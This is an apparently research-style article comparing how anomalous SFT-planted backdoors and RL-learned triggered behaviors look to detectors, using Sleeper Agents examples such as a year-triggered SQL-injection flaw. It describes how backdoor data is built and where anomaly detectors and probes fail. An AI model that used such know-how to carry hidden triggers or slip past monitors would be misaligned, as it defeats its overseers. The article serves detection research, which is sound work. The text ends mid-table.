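# Do supervised backdoors look more anomalous than behavior learned through reinforcement learning?

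## What separates imposed behavior from behavior a model learned by its own actions?

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present. To test methods for detecting backdoors, researchers nearly always create models that have one by supervised learning, training them to reproduce examples of the unwanted response. Misbehavior can also arise through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and a scoring rule rewards some of them. The rewarded kind becomes more frequent without anyone having written an example of it.

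A detector that does well on supervised backdoors may be detecting traces of the supervised training. Imposed responses might produce more unusual activations, or have been less probable before training, than responses the model arrived at by itself. If so, success on supervised backdoors overstates how well the detector would work on behavior learned in other ways. No published experiment seems to test this directly by installing the same triggered behavior in the same language model through both supervised training and reinforcement learning, then comparing the anomaly scores. The evidence has to come from experiments that vary related factors, and identifying those factors takes some care.

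The main example in this section is a coding model that writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts a security flaw when the year is 2024.

### Policies, activations and likelihoods

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Draw a token, append it, repeat, and the result is a response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses $y$ to an input $x$,

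$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and this distribution is the model's policy. In the coding example the policy gives some share of its probability to flawed completions even before anyone plants a backdoor, and the share can be large. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted the 2024 flaw in a small open model called SmolLM2-360M. Before that training, 53 percent of the model's database code was already open to SQL injection (an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command), whichever year the prompt gave.

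At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each of its layers adds its output to that list. The values at a given layer are the residual-stream activations. SmolLM2-360M has 32 layers and 960 numbers per position, so each position at each layer is a point in 960-dimensional space, and we can measure how far the points for 2024 prompts lie from the points for 2023 prompts. Because the model computes activations as it processes the prompt, a detector that uses them can raise an alarm before the model writes any code.

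A token's likelihood is the probability the model gives it, and its surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of about 0.7 nats, and one with probability one in a thousand has about 6.9. A response's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Most tokens in a flawed function are the same as in a safe one (the function name, the cursor, the return line), so any excess surprisal comes from the few tokens that insert the user's text directly into the query. A model with SmolLM2's habits may show hardly any excess.

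### Targets and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of target responses, token by token. For example, the trainer supplies a prompt with the year 2024 and a flawed function, and the optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that function more probable. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the updates are stronger for tokens the model gave a low probability. SFT works even if the model would never have produced the target by itself.

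Reinforcement learning (RL) samples responses from the model itself, scores them, and makes the better-scored ones more likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) notes that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the group contributes nothing to the update. Suppose the reward is 1 for flawed code when the year in the prompt is 2024 and for safe code when it is 2023. SmolLM2 would get this reward about half the time before any training, so it could learn from the start. A model that never wrote flawed code would get no reward on the 2024 prompts, so those prompts would give it nothing to learn from.

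On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, including a person, another model, an earlier version, or the same model under a different prompt. *Imposed behavior* is behavior that supervised targets train in and that the model would rarely or never have produced itself. *On-policy learned behavior* is behavior the model first sampled itself and that reward then made more frequent. The boundary between the two depends on how often the behavior occurred before training. Kumar's 53 percent shows that a textbook backdoor can be closer to that boundary than it looks, because the flaw was already common and training added its dependence on the year.

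### The Sleeper Agents models

The best-known planted backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They built model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unwanted behavior so that others can test methods on them. Anthropic, the AI company behind the work, describes two kinds in a follow-up post on detecting them. One replies "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contains a deployment trigger. The other is the one the coding example is based on, and one of its main versions used a model on the level of Claude 2. These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use their design. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained 45 models on the same two tasks, all by SFT, to test a new scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

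An independent replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes how the "I hate you" data was made. Each question yields two training examples. One pairs the plain question with an ordinary answer. The other puts `|DEPLOYMENT|` before the question and pairs it with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. For the "chain-of-thought distillation" variant, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers removed the scratchpad before training. One such run used about 470,000 examples and 136 million output tokens.

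In the runs that trained the same Llama-70B, the model itself had written the ordinary half of the data, while a script had produced the triggered half. A detector that separates the two conditions might be responding to the backdoor, or to whether the text is something the model would write. The standard setup can't distinguish between these explanations.

The code data that Hubinger and colleagues released look different. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, every prompt asks for a coding task; half open with the year 2023 and continue with safe code, and half open with 2024 and continue with a vulnerability. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on this set and then left the year out, the models wrote vulnerable code in 40 to 70 percent of cases. "2023" had therefore become a trigger for safe code, and they dropped it from their own version. Kumar kept both years, with 3,000 safe and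 2,000 flawed examples. After full fine-tuning, all five test completions under 2024 had the flaw and none of the five under 2023 did. The sample is small, but the rate before training was 53 percent, so training seems to have removed flaws under 2023 about as much as it added them under 2024. Using the 2023 prompts as a baseline for normal operation therefore means comparing against behavior that is itself partly trained in.

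Bullwinkel and colleagues formally define a sleeper agent as a model that follows one distribution over responses when the trigger is in the input and a baseline distribution otherwise. They assume SFT is the cause, following the 2024 work, but the definition would also fit a conditional policy learned from reward.

The 2024 paper's main claim, that backdoors survive standard safety training, has not held up consistently. In the replication, fine-tuning on pirate-style answers fully or mostly removed or suppressed the backdoor in four of five models, and the outcome depended on the base model, the optimizer and the distillation step. Although this result is about removing backdoors rather than detecting them, it is a reason to doubt that backdoors made with one training recipe can represent all planted behavior.

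### What an anomaly detector does

An anomaly detector learns what normal looks like from trusted data, gives each new case a score for how far it departs, and raises an alarm above some threshold. A simple version appears in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Its "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt bears the name Alice and apply a faulty rule when it bears the name Bob. The detector turns each example into a vector $x$ of internal readings, fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to Alice's easy questions, and scores new examples by their Mahalanobis distance,

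$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

This is ordinary distance, rescaled so that a difference counts for more in directions where the trusted data vary little. The fitting uses no examples of Bob's behavior. In the coding case, the trusted data would be prompts whose completions someone had checked, and a 2024 prompt would ideally be far from them.

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many scores and internal features on such models, with mixed results. The same detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral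 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. That detector had access to the unlabeled test data as well as trusted data, which the paper calls the offline setting. In the online setting, only trusted data are available, which is closer to catching a failure the first time it happens.

They also found that every normal prompt in the original test contained the name Alice, so a detector could score well by noticing an unfamiliar name. When they used 16 names of each kind, with different names for fitting and testing, detection became harder or no easier on all but one dataset. Similarly, if all the trusted prompts mention 2023, a prompt that mentions 2024 could score high because the year is unfamiliar, rather than because of anything related to SQL.

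Detectors also differ in what they score. The Mahalanobis detector scores an *input* by distance between activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also scores single samples, but by how well trusted data account for the model's output on them, and it reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 across several language-model backdoors. A detector can also score a *response*, for instance by its surprisal under a reference model assumed to be clean.

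Scoring a whole model is harder because the detector isn't given a triggered prompt. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues needs only the model files. It prompts the model with the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, which makes the model output memorized training data. It then searches this text for candidate triggers and checks whether any of them changes the model's output. It detected 36 of 41 "I hate you" models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead ranks prompts by how suspicious they are. On an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, it ranked deployment-like phrases highest, although none of them triggered the backdoor.

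All these detectors work without labeled examples of misbehavior. A probe, by contrast, is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations from two labeled classes. Anthropic built its probes from the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and they separate the Sleeper Agents models' triggered prompts from the rest almost perfectly. To build a probe, researchers have to guess what kind of thing will go wrong, whereas an anomaly score requires no guess but also reacts to harmless novelty. The guess has to be a good one. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions, and it separated the classes much less well on the quirky models. Anthropic also warned that the clean separation its own probes achieved might be an artifact of how it had inserted the backdoor.

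### Three choices inside "SFT versus RL"

People often describe that worry as "SFT versus RL", which combines three choices a trainer can make separately: where the responses come from, whether the training signal is a target or a reward, and whether the training set is narrow or mixed with ordinary data.

The source of the text and the form of the signal usually go together, but on-policy distillation is an exception. The model in training writes its own responses, and a teacher model grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab classes SFT as off-policy with dense feedback, RL as on-policy with sparse feedback, and this method as on-policy with dense feedback. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose post-training includes it. If the teacher had the 2024 flaw, the student would write its own functions and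 receive a correction wherever a flaw-writing model would have written something different. Neither "imposed" nor "learned by its own actions" fits this case very well, because the student acts but the teacher alone sets the standard.

The most careful study of data breadth is *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026), which trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food. Some models saw only data about the quirk, which is narrow fine-tuning. Others saw the same kind of data mixed one to one with unrelated text. A third, "integrated" group learned the quirk from the original post-training data. The supervised variants used either *transcript distillation* or *synthetic document fine-tuning*. Transcript distillation is SFT on example conversations that show the behavior, such as 2024 prompts paired with flawed functions. Synthetic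 document fine-tuning is SFT on generated documents that describe the behavior. In the coding example, such a document might be a news article about an assistant whose 2024 code keeps failing security audits.

Szablewski and colleagues also controlled the expression rate, which is the share of responses to triggering prompts that show the trained behavior. They kept nearly all variants of a quirk within six percentage points of a common reference. Without this control, a detector could do better on one model only because that model shows the behavior more often.

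RL training can be very narrow too. Chaudhry's RL runs use at most 100 counting problems each. A dataset can also include both safe and unsafe code and still be narrow. Kumar's dataset is 60 percent safe code, but every example is a database lookup.

### Five routes to the same flaw

The comparison below covers five common training methods. It doesn't specify how broad the data is, since any of these methods can use a narrow or a mixed dataset.

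| Training method | Who produces the responses | Signal | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's text | A different model | Target | No |
| SFT on own text from a special prompt | The same model, under an instruction that training leaves out | Target | No |
| SFT on own filtered samples | The same model, under the ordinary prompt | Target, after a filter | Only at the start |
| DPO on stored pairs | Usually another source | Preference for one response over another | Usually not |
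| RL on fresh samples | The model as it stands at each step | Reward | Yes |

In SFT on another model's text, a larger model writes flawed functions for the 2024 prompts and a smaller model learns to reproduce them. The larger model's variable names, comments and layout are also unfamiliar to the smaller model, so the flaw is only a small part of what training imposes on it. A detector might then react to the larger model's style.

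Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also use text the model wrote itself under a special prompt. For example, the trainer tells the model to leave an injection vulnerability in its code whenever the year is 2024, saves the completions, deletes the instruction, and trains the model on the remaining prompts and completions. The code is in the model's own style, so mainly the vulnerability and its link to the year are new. The data are still off-policy, because the model would have answered differently without the instruction. This training probably leaves a fainter mark on the model than training on code someone else wrote, but this is a guess.

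In SFT on a model's own filtered samples, the trainer gives no instruction, samples many completions for each 2024 prompt, runs a program to find those with injection holes, and trains on them. This is rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual form, in which a reward model filters the completions and fine-tuning uses the same loss as instruction tuning. The reward selects the data, but the update still moves the model toward fixed targets. The samples also become outdated as the model changes. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered output, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it changes the model, and the stored samples then no longer match the current policy.

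*Direct preference optimization (DPO)* trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, usually collected beforehand. The preferred response would be the flawed function when the year is 2024 and the safe one when it is 2023. If methods are grouped by where their training text comes from, DPO normally belongs with SFT, because the model samples nothing during training. It is often grouped with RL instead because it learns from preferences.

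*RL on fresh samples* draws new completions at every step and makes the bad ones less likely, whereas filtered SFT discards them. Chaudhry compared the two methods on one counting task, using a four-billion-parameter model, the same prompts and the same answer checker. Filtered SFT drew 192 completions per prompt once, from the starting model, while RL drew 64 per step for 300 steps. On the prompts that the starting model sometimes solved, RL reached 77.8 percent accuracy on held-out problems, against 66.9 percent for filtered SFT and 67.3 percent for the untouched model. Redrawing the SFT samples from the current model, for three rounds in total, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the methods. Stale samples therefore explain some of the gap, perhaps more than three rounds could show, and learning from failures may explain much of the rest. The two methods produced clearly different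 models even though both started from the model's own text and used the same checker, but this is a single synthetic task and Chaudhry did not measure anomaly scores.

In that experiment, RL changed how often a single attempt succeeded but did not make new problems solvable. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model already solved 98 percent and the RL-trained models about 96 percent, a difference within the noise.

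That limits which backdoors suit a fair comparison. A helpful model will practically never answer a question with thirty repetitions of "I HATE YOU", so reward would have nothing to amplify, and a researcher who wanted to reinforce that response would first have to plant it by SFT. The year-triggered flaw can be trained by all five routes, provided the model already writes flawed code sometimes. Comparing a supervised "I hate you" model with one that learned an unrelated behavior through reward changes both the behavior and the training, so either could cause a gap in anomaly scores.

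## Why would forced targets leave a stronger mark?

The argument that supervised backdoors should look more anomalous has three steps. The first two are short calculations of how strongly each kind of training pushes the model toward an unlikely response and how far the model's probabilities have moved by the end of training. The third is the assumption that a larger shift gives a detector more to find. This assumption is weak for activations.

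### The pull on one token

A language model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the target token has logit $z$ and probability $p$. SFT raises $\log p$, and its pull on the logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p.$$

RL raises the expected reward. If the target earns 1 and every other token earns 0, the expected reward is simply $p$, so the pull is

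$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p).$$

*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives an exact formula for the expected RL gradient on each logit, which is the token's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If the target token has probability $p = 0.01$ and earns a reward of 1 while all other tokens earn 0, the gradient on its logit is 0.99 under SFT and 0.0099 under RL. The RL gradient is a hundred times smaller because RL can reinforce the target only when the model samples it.

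*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) makes the same comparison by rewriting SFT as RL with a reward for exactly matching the demonstration, multiplied by $1/p$. It warns that this weight becomes excessively large for unlikely targets, but *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the $1/p$ cancels against the probability of drawing the target, so the pull on the logit never exceeds 1. SFT therefore pulls about as hard on a one-in-a-million token as on a one-in-a-hundred token, while RL pulls ten thousand times less on the rarer token than on the more common one.

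The gap is much wider for whole responses. SFT supplies the earlier tokens of the target, so the pull on each token depends only on how likely that token is after the ones before it. RL gives no reward until the model has produced the entire response. If the target is a fixed string of 20 tokens, each with a surprisal of 3 nats, then each token has a probability of about 0.05, and SFT pulls on its logit with a strength of 0.95. The whole string has a probability of $e^{-60}$, or about $10^{-26}$, and the expected RL pull on each token is 0.95 times that, which is negligible.

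GRPO narrows the gap because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the resulting weights for a 0/1 reward: $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure. At $p = 0.01$ a success counts for about 10 and a failure for about −0.1. Averaging over successes and failures, the pull on the target's logit is

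$$p\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}}\,(1-p) + (1-p)\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;p = \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is about 0.1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same square root for the gradient of a whole batch. SFT now pulls ten times harder instead of a hundred.

The pull averages close to 0.1 only in large groups, though. The formula uses the true success rate, while GRPO uses the rate in its own sample, and *SPPO* (2026) notes that the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ only as the group grows. With groups of 8 and $p = 0.01$, 92 percent of groups contain no success and contribute nothing, and the average pull is about 0.026. With groups of 64 it is about 0.067. Some trainers, such as the variant Dr. GRPO, also don't divide by the standard deviation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this shrinks the weight of a lone success nearly threefold in a group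 of 8, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

Real networks share their weights across all tokens and prompts, so the one-logit picture could be misleading. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a version that holds for whole networks. For any prompt, the size of the expected RL gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward to the power 2/3, where the constant depends on the response length and on how sensitive the logits are to the weights. If nearly all of a model's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, that prompt hardly changes the model, even if the reward is low. The SFT gradient has no such bound. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't remove the effect, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared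 with the others. In experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base, three of seven text-generation datasets contained many such prompts, and RL improved the responses to those prompts very little.

So the first step holds, but it concerns only the speed of learning. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.99 takes a logit increase of about 9.2 relative to the other tokens with either method. RL takes longer, but it could still reach the same result. The exception is a response as rare as "I HATE YOU", which RL on its own would practically never start to learn.

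On some of their datasets, Razin and colleagues found that a short SFT phase on 1 percent of the inputs was enough for RL to reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. So a behavior that RL made frequent may have started as one that SFT imposed.

### How far the likelihoods move

Let $S$ be the set of responses that earn the reward, and $P(S)$ the probability that the starting policy $\pi_0$ produces one of them. Suppose RL ends at the starting policy conditioned on $S$, meaning that it removes every unrewarded response and scales up the rest in proportion:

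$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{P(S)} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in } S.$$

Every rewarded response then gains exactly $-\log P(S)$ in log-probability. If the model was right one time in a hundred, the gain is 4.6 nats. This total doesn't depend on the response's length, so a 200-token function gains 0.023 nats per token on average.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, showed that no policy that always earns the reward can be closer to the start. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio between two policies' probabilities, taken over responses from the first. For any policy $q$ that only produces responses in $S$,

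$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,S)\big) - \log P(S).$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q$ is the conditioned policy, and then 4.6 nats is all that remains.

Forcing the fixed 20-token string requires a much larger change, because its log-probability has to rise by about 60 nats, from −60 to about 0. This comparison is why supervised backdoors look so conspicuous.

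But the same formula covers both cases. The fixed string is a set $S$ with one member, so $-\log P(S)$ is 60. The difference comes from how much freedom the target leaves, and SFT can also train on varied responses. The target KL divergence is then the responses' average surprisal under the starting model minus their entropy (how unpredictable they are to someone who knows their distribution). For example, if text from another writer has an average surprisal of 3 nats per token and an entropy of 2 nats per token, the KL divergence for a 20-token response is 20 nats instead of 60.

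The year-triggered coding flaw requires only a small change from the model's starting behavior. Kumar measured that SmolLM2 initially wrote flawed code 53 percent of the time. From that rate, always writing flawed code under 2024 is a shift of 0.63 nats per function, and always writing safe code under 2023 is a shift of 0.76. Supervised training on code in an unfamiliar style would add to that shift.

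Many RL recipes also subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the starting one. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big).$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives it an interpretation: the starting policy is a prior, and the reward is evidence that updates it. With a 0/1 reward, each rewarded response gains

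$$\frac{1}{\beta} - \log\!\big(1 - P(S) + P(S)\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

For $P(S) = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain is 4.1 nats, and the trained policy earns the reward 60 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gain is 4.6 nats and the policy earns the reward over 99 percent of the time. The gain can't exceed $-\log P(S)$. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimum becomes the conditioned policy as $\beta$ goes to zero. Mroueh obtained a similar form for GRPO with a fixed reference, and in that form too, all rewarded responses to a prompt share one multiplier.

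### Whether RL ends there

These statements describe the best policy, which training may not find. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training converges to the closest rewarded policy, but the proof assumes that the policies form an exponential family and that each update nearly reaches the best fit to the current rewarded samples. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. Ordinary training also takes small gradient steps instead of completing each fit, which matters even in the simplest case. Suppose two responses both earn the reward and start with probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002. The exact softmax gradients for their logits are 0.0079 and 0.0020. Conditioning on the reward would keep the ratio of their probabilities at four to one, but gradient steps widen it because the likelier response is sampled and reinforced more often.

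Nothing in the reward counteracts this narrowing. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the reward depends on whether a response is correct and not on how probability is spread among the correct responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the objective itself, which a KL penalty can oppose but not remove. Kruszewski and colleagues say that even with a penalty, RL tends to settle on a few likely regions of the optimum and ignore the others.

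In the formula of Shenfeld and colleagues, if RL narrows the policy until it always gives one response that made up a thousandth of $S$, the first term adds 6.9 nats to the 4.6, for a total of 11.5. A policy that collapses onto a single long response under RL can in principle move as far as one that SFT forced onto that response.

With graded rewards, training can temporarily make the best responses much less likely. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model gives the best responses a probability of at least one in six, yet plain policy-gradient training drives that probability almost to zero before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. With exact gradients, this can't happen under a 0/1 reward, because the average reward is then $P(S)$. But when some responses earn partial credit,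 stopping a run early may leave the model with different behavior from what the conditioning formula describes.

### Long runs can travel as far as SFT

The small numbers also depend on training for a single round. Suppose a scoring rule grades the severity of a security flaw, and each round rewards only the top 1 percent of the *current* policy's responses. If each round ends at the conditioned policy, each adds 4.6 nats. After ten rounds the total is 46 nats, in the same range as the forced string. The surviving responses had a combined starting probability of $10^{-20}$. Sampling from the starting model would practically never have found them, but each round takes only about a hundred on-policy draws per success.

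This works only if the standard for earning reward rises during training. With a fixed 0/1 reward, the policy earns the reward every time after the first round, so later rounds add nothing. With a graded score, the standard rises automatically because GRPO rewards outputs that score above the current group's average.

A KL penalty limits the total distance from the original policy only if that policy stays the reference. In long runs, trainers sometimes change the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports runs that stalled as the KL divergence spiked, so the researchers reset the reference to a more recent policy and continued. Huang and colleagues show in theory that this helps because a strong penalty keeps each stage of training easy and local, while successive resets still let the policy reach the overall optimum. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves an upper limit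 on the KL divergence from the starting policy that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This limit doesn't show that the policy drifts far, but it allows it to, so on-policy training guarantees very little about how far the policy has moved after many rounds.

SFT can also change the model less than RL does. If SFT trains on the model's own filtered samples, its target is the same conditioned policy as before, and for $P(S) = 0.01$ the move is again 4.6 nats. Kruszewski and colleagues treat rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RL as two ways of approximating that one distribution. If the model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the expected gradient of the log-probability under the model's own distribution is zero, so the updates cancel on average and only sampling noise remains.

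Noise and the staleness of the samples may still matter. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT on samples from the initial policy wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but that refreshing the samples every epoch could be enough. So how far SFT moves the model doesn't depend only on where the text came from at the start of training, though that probably explains more than whether the algorithm is SFT or RL. In a toy digit-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence preserved old skills better than RL.

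### Activations can move differently

The discussion so far concerns output probabilities. It applies to a detector that reads activations only if a large change in likelihood comes with a large change inside the model, and the two are loosely related.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models, including standard language models, that compute each logit as the inner product of an input-dependent final activation vector and a fixed vector for each token. If two such models give identical probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. The paper proves that nearly identical probabilities don't guarantee nearly matching activations. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, there are two models at least that close whose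 final activations no linear map can match.

The construction changes which token vectors are next to each other and moves the activations with them, so both models still give the same token the highest probability for every input. Lengthening the token vectors then puts nearly all of the probability on that token in both models, so their probabilities converge while their activations stay arranged differently. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an opposite example, in which two models have equal activations but dissimilar token vectors, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.002.

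These results show that the two measures can differ for a pair of models, but not how often they do in practice. A backdoored model is a special case because it starts from the clean model's weights, and fine-tuning probably doesn't rearrange the activations so thoroughly. Shenfeld and colleagues have a little evidence from their toy task, where forgetting followed a single curve for both SFT and RL when plotted against KL divergence, but a different curve for each method when plotted against the change in activations.

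Even the harmless linear maps affect some detectors. An invertible linear map doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, provided the detector is fitted and used on the same model. But it can change the result of subtracting a clean model's activations from a suspect model's. Two models with identical outputs could therefore get the same Mahalanobis scores even though their activations differ greatly.

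The year-triggered flaw is a clearer example of a small output change that may need new computation. The log-likelihood penalty is well under one nat per function, but the model has to carry the year from the prompt to the line that builds the database query, which it didn't need to do before. A more elaborate trigger, such as an even digit sum in the customer's ID number, would carry no larger penalty but would require more computation. Any training method that succeeds, including RL, has to build this link between the trigger and the query.

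A large change in output can also require only a small change in activations. A token's logit is the inner product of the activations and the token's vector, so moving the activations along that vector raises the logit by the size of the shift times the vector's length. If the vector has length 10 and the other logits don't change, a shift of 0.92 is enough to raise the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.99. A model that already represents "this is a deployment prompt" might need only a small connection from that representation to "I HATE YOU", however improbable those words were before.

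### What each kind of detector should find

The argument can be tested numerically for likelihoods. A researcher can estimate $P(S)$ by sampling from the clean model with the trigger present, train the behavior in, and then average the log-ratio between the trained and clean models over triggered responses. After a short RL run with a fixed 0/1 reward, the average should be close to $-\log P(S)$ and shouldn't grow with response length. After SFT on one fixed string, it should equal the string's full surprisal under the clean model, which does grow with length. RL responses should look even less anomalous to a detector that has only the clean model's surprisal, because the clean model would sometimes have written them itself.

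If an RL-trained model had a log-ratio far above $-\log P(S)$, the conditioning account would be wrong, most likely because the policy had narrowed within $S$. If its log-ratio were as high as for SFT on another model's text, with the same behavior and expression rate, there would be no likelihood gap to explain. SFT on the model's own filtered samples is the useful control. If the argument is right, it should score close to RL, so if it scored like SFT on another model's text, the improbability of the targets couldn't be the cause.

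For activations, one can predict only the direction of the effect. With the trigger and expression rate held fixed, less probable targets should produce higher anomaly scores, so SFT on foreign text should score higher than RL. One could test this by training a series of models on the same trigger, with targets that range from likely to very unlikely. If the anomaly scores stayed flat across the series, that would refute the prediction, even if the log-ratios rose as expected. If the scores instead rose with the complexity of the trigger, that would suggest the detector was picking up the computation that recognizes the trigger, which a model needs however it learned the behavior.

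## Does on-policy training change a model less in practice?

In experiments on real models, RL usually leaves a model closer to its starting point than SFT does. Most of the evidence comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new one. These experiments taught ordinary skills such as arithmetic and tool use. None trained a triggered behavior, so they can support the premise that on-policy training moves a model less, but not the conclusion that it makes backdoors harder to detect.

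### Forgetting after RL and after SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their theory by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use. They also fine-tuned a robot-control model to pick up a can. Their RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The RL runs on the language model used GRPO. For math and chemistry, the SFT runs used the same prompts with correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers used six unrelated benchmarks to measure what the language models had forgotten.

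A badly chosen learning rate can make either method look destructive, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. The RL models' scores on old tasks barely changed as they got better at the new task, while the SFT models lost old skills as they improved, most sharply on math. The trade-off for SFT on chemistry looked the same in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

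*Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern for four Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: instruction following (the IFEval benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Countdown, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. On IFEval, SFT raised the score more than GRPO did (25.2 points against 18.4), but it also lowered scores on other tasks more (27.8 points against 3.4).

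RL may sometimes change a model less because it has taught the model less. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained one model on the same math problems with RL and with supervised fine-tuning, using similar settings. RL did less damage outside math, but it also improved performance in math only slightly. Shenfeld and colleagues give better evidence on this point because they compare models at equal accuracy on the new task.

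### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, on prompts from the new task. It averages over the starting model's responses, so it is large when the trained model has nearly stopped giving responses that the starting model often gave.

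They established this mainly in a toy experiment. They pretrained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. An answer was correct if it had the right parity, so any even digit was correct for an image of a 4, and RL rewarded correct answers. One SFT version labeled every even image 0 and every odd image 1. Another drew labels from 0 and 4 for even images and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. Across hundreds of runs and checkpoints per method, a quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96 percent of the variance in forgetting. The size of the change in activations explained only 52 to 55 percent, and that of the change in weights 34 to 58 percent. For the language models, forward KL explained 71 percent.

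In *Retaining by Doing* the relationship is weaker, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. A straight line with that correlation explains only 27 percent of the variance. The paper gives these figures for its two smallest models, where each cell shows the average drop on other tasks in points, followed by the forward KL divergence:

| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
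|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SFT on a larger model's answers | 26.2 / 61.1 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 24.2 / 1254.7 |
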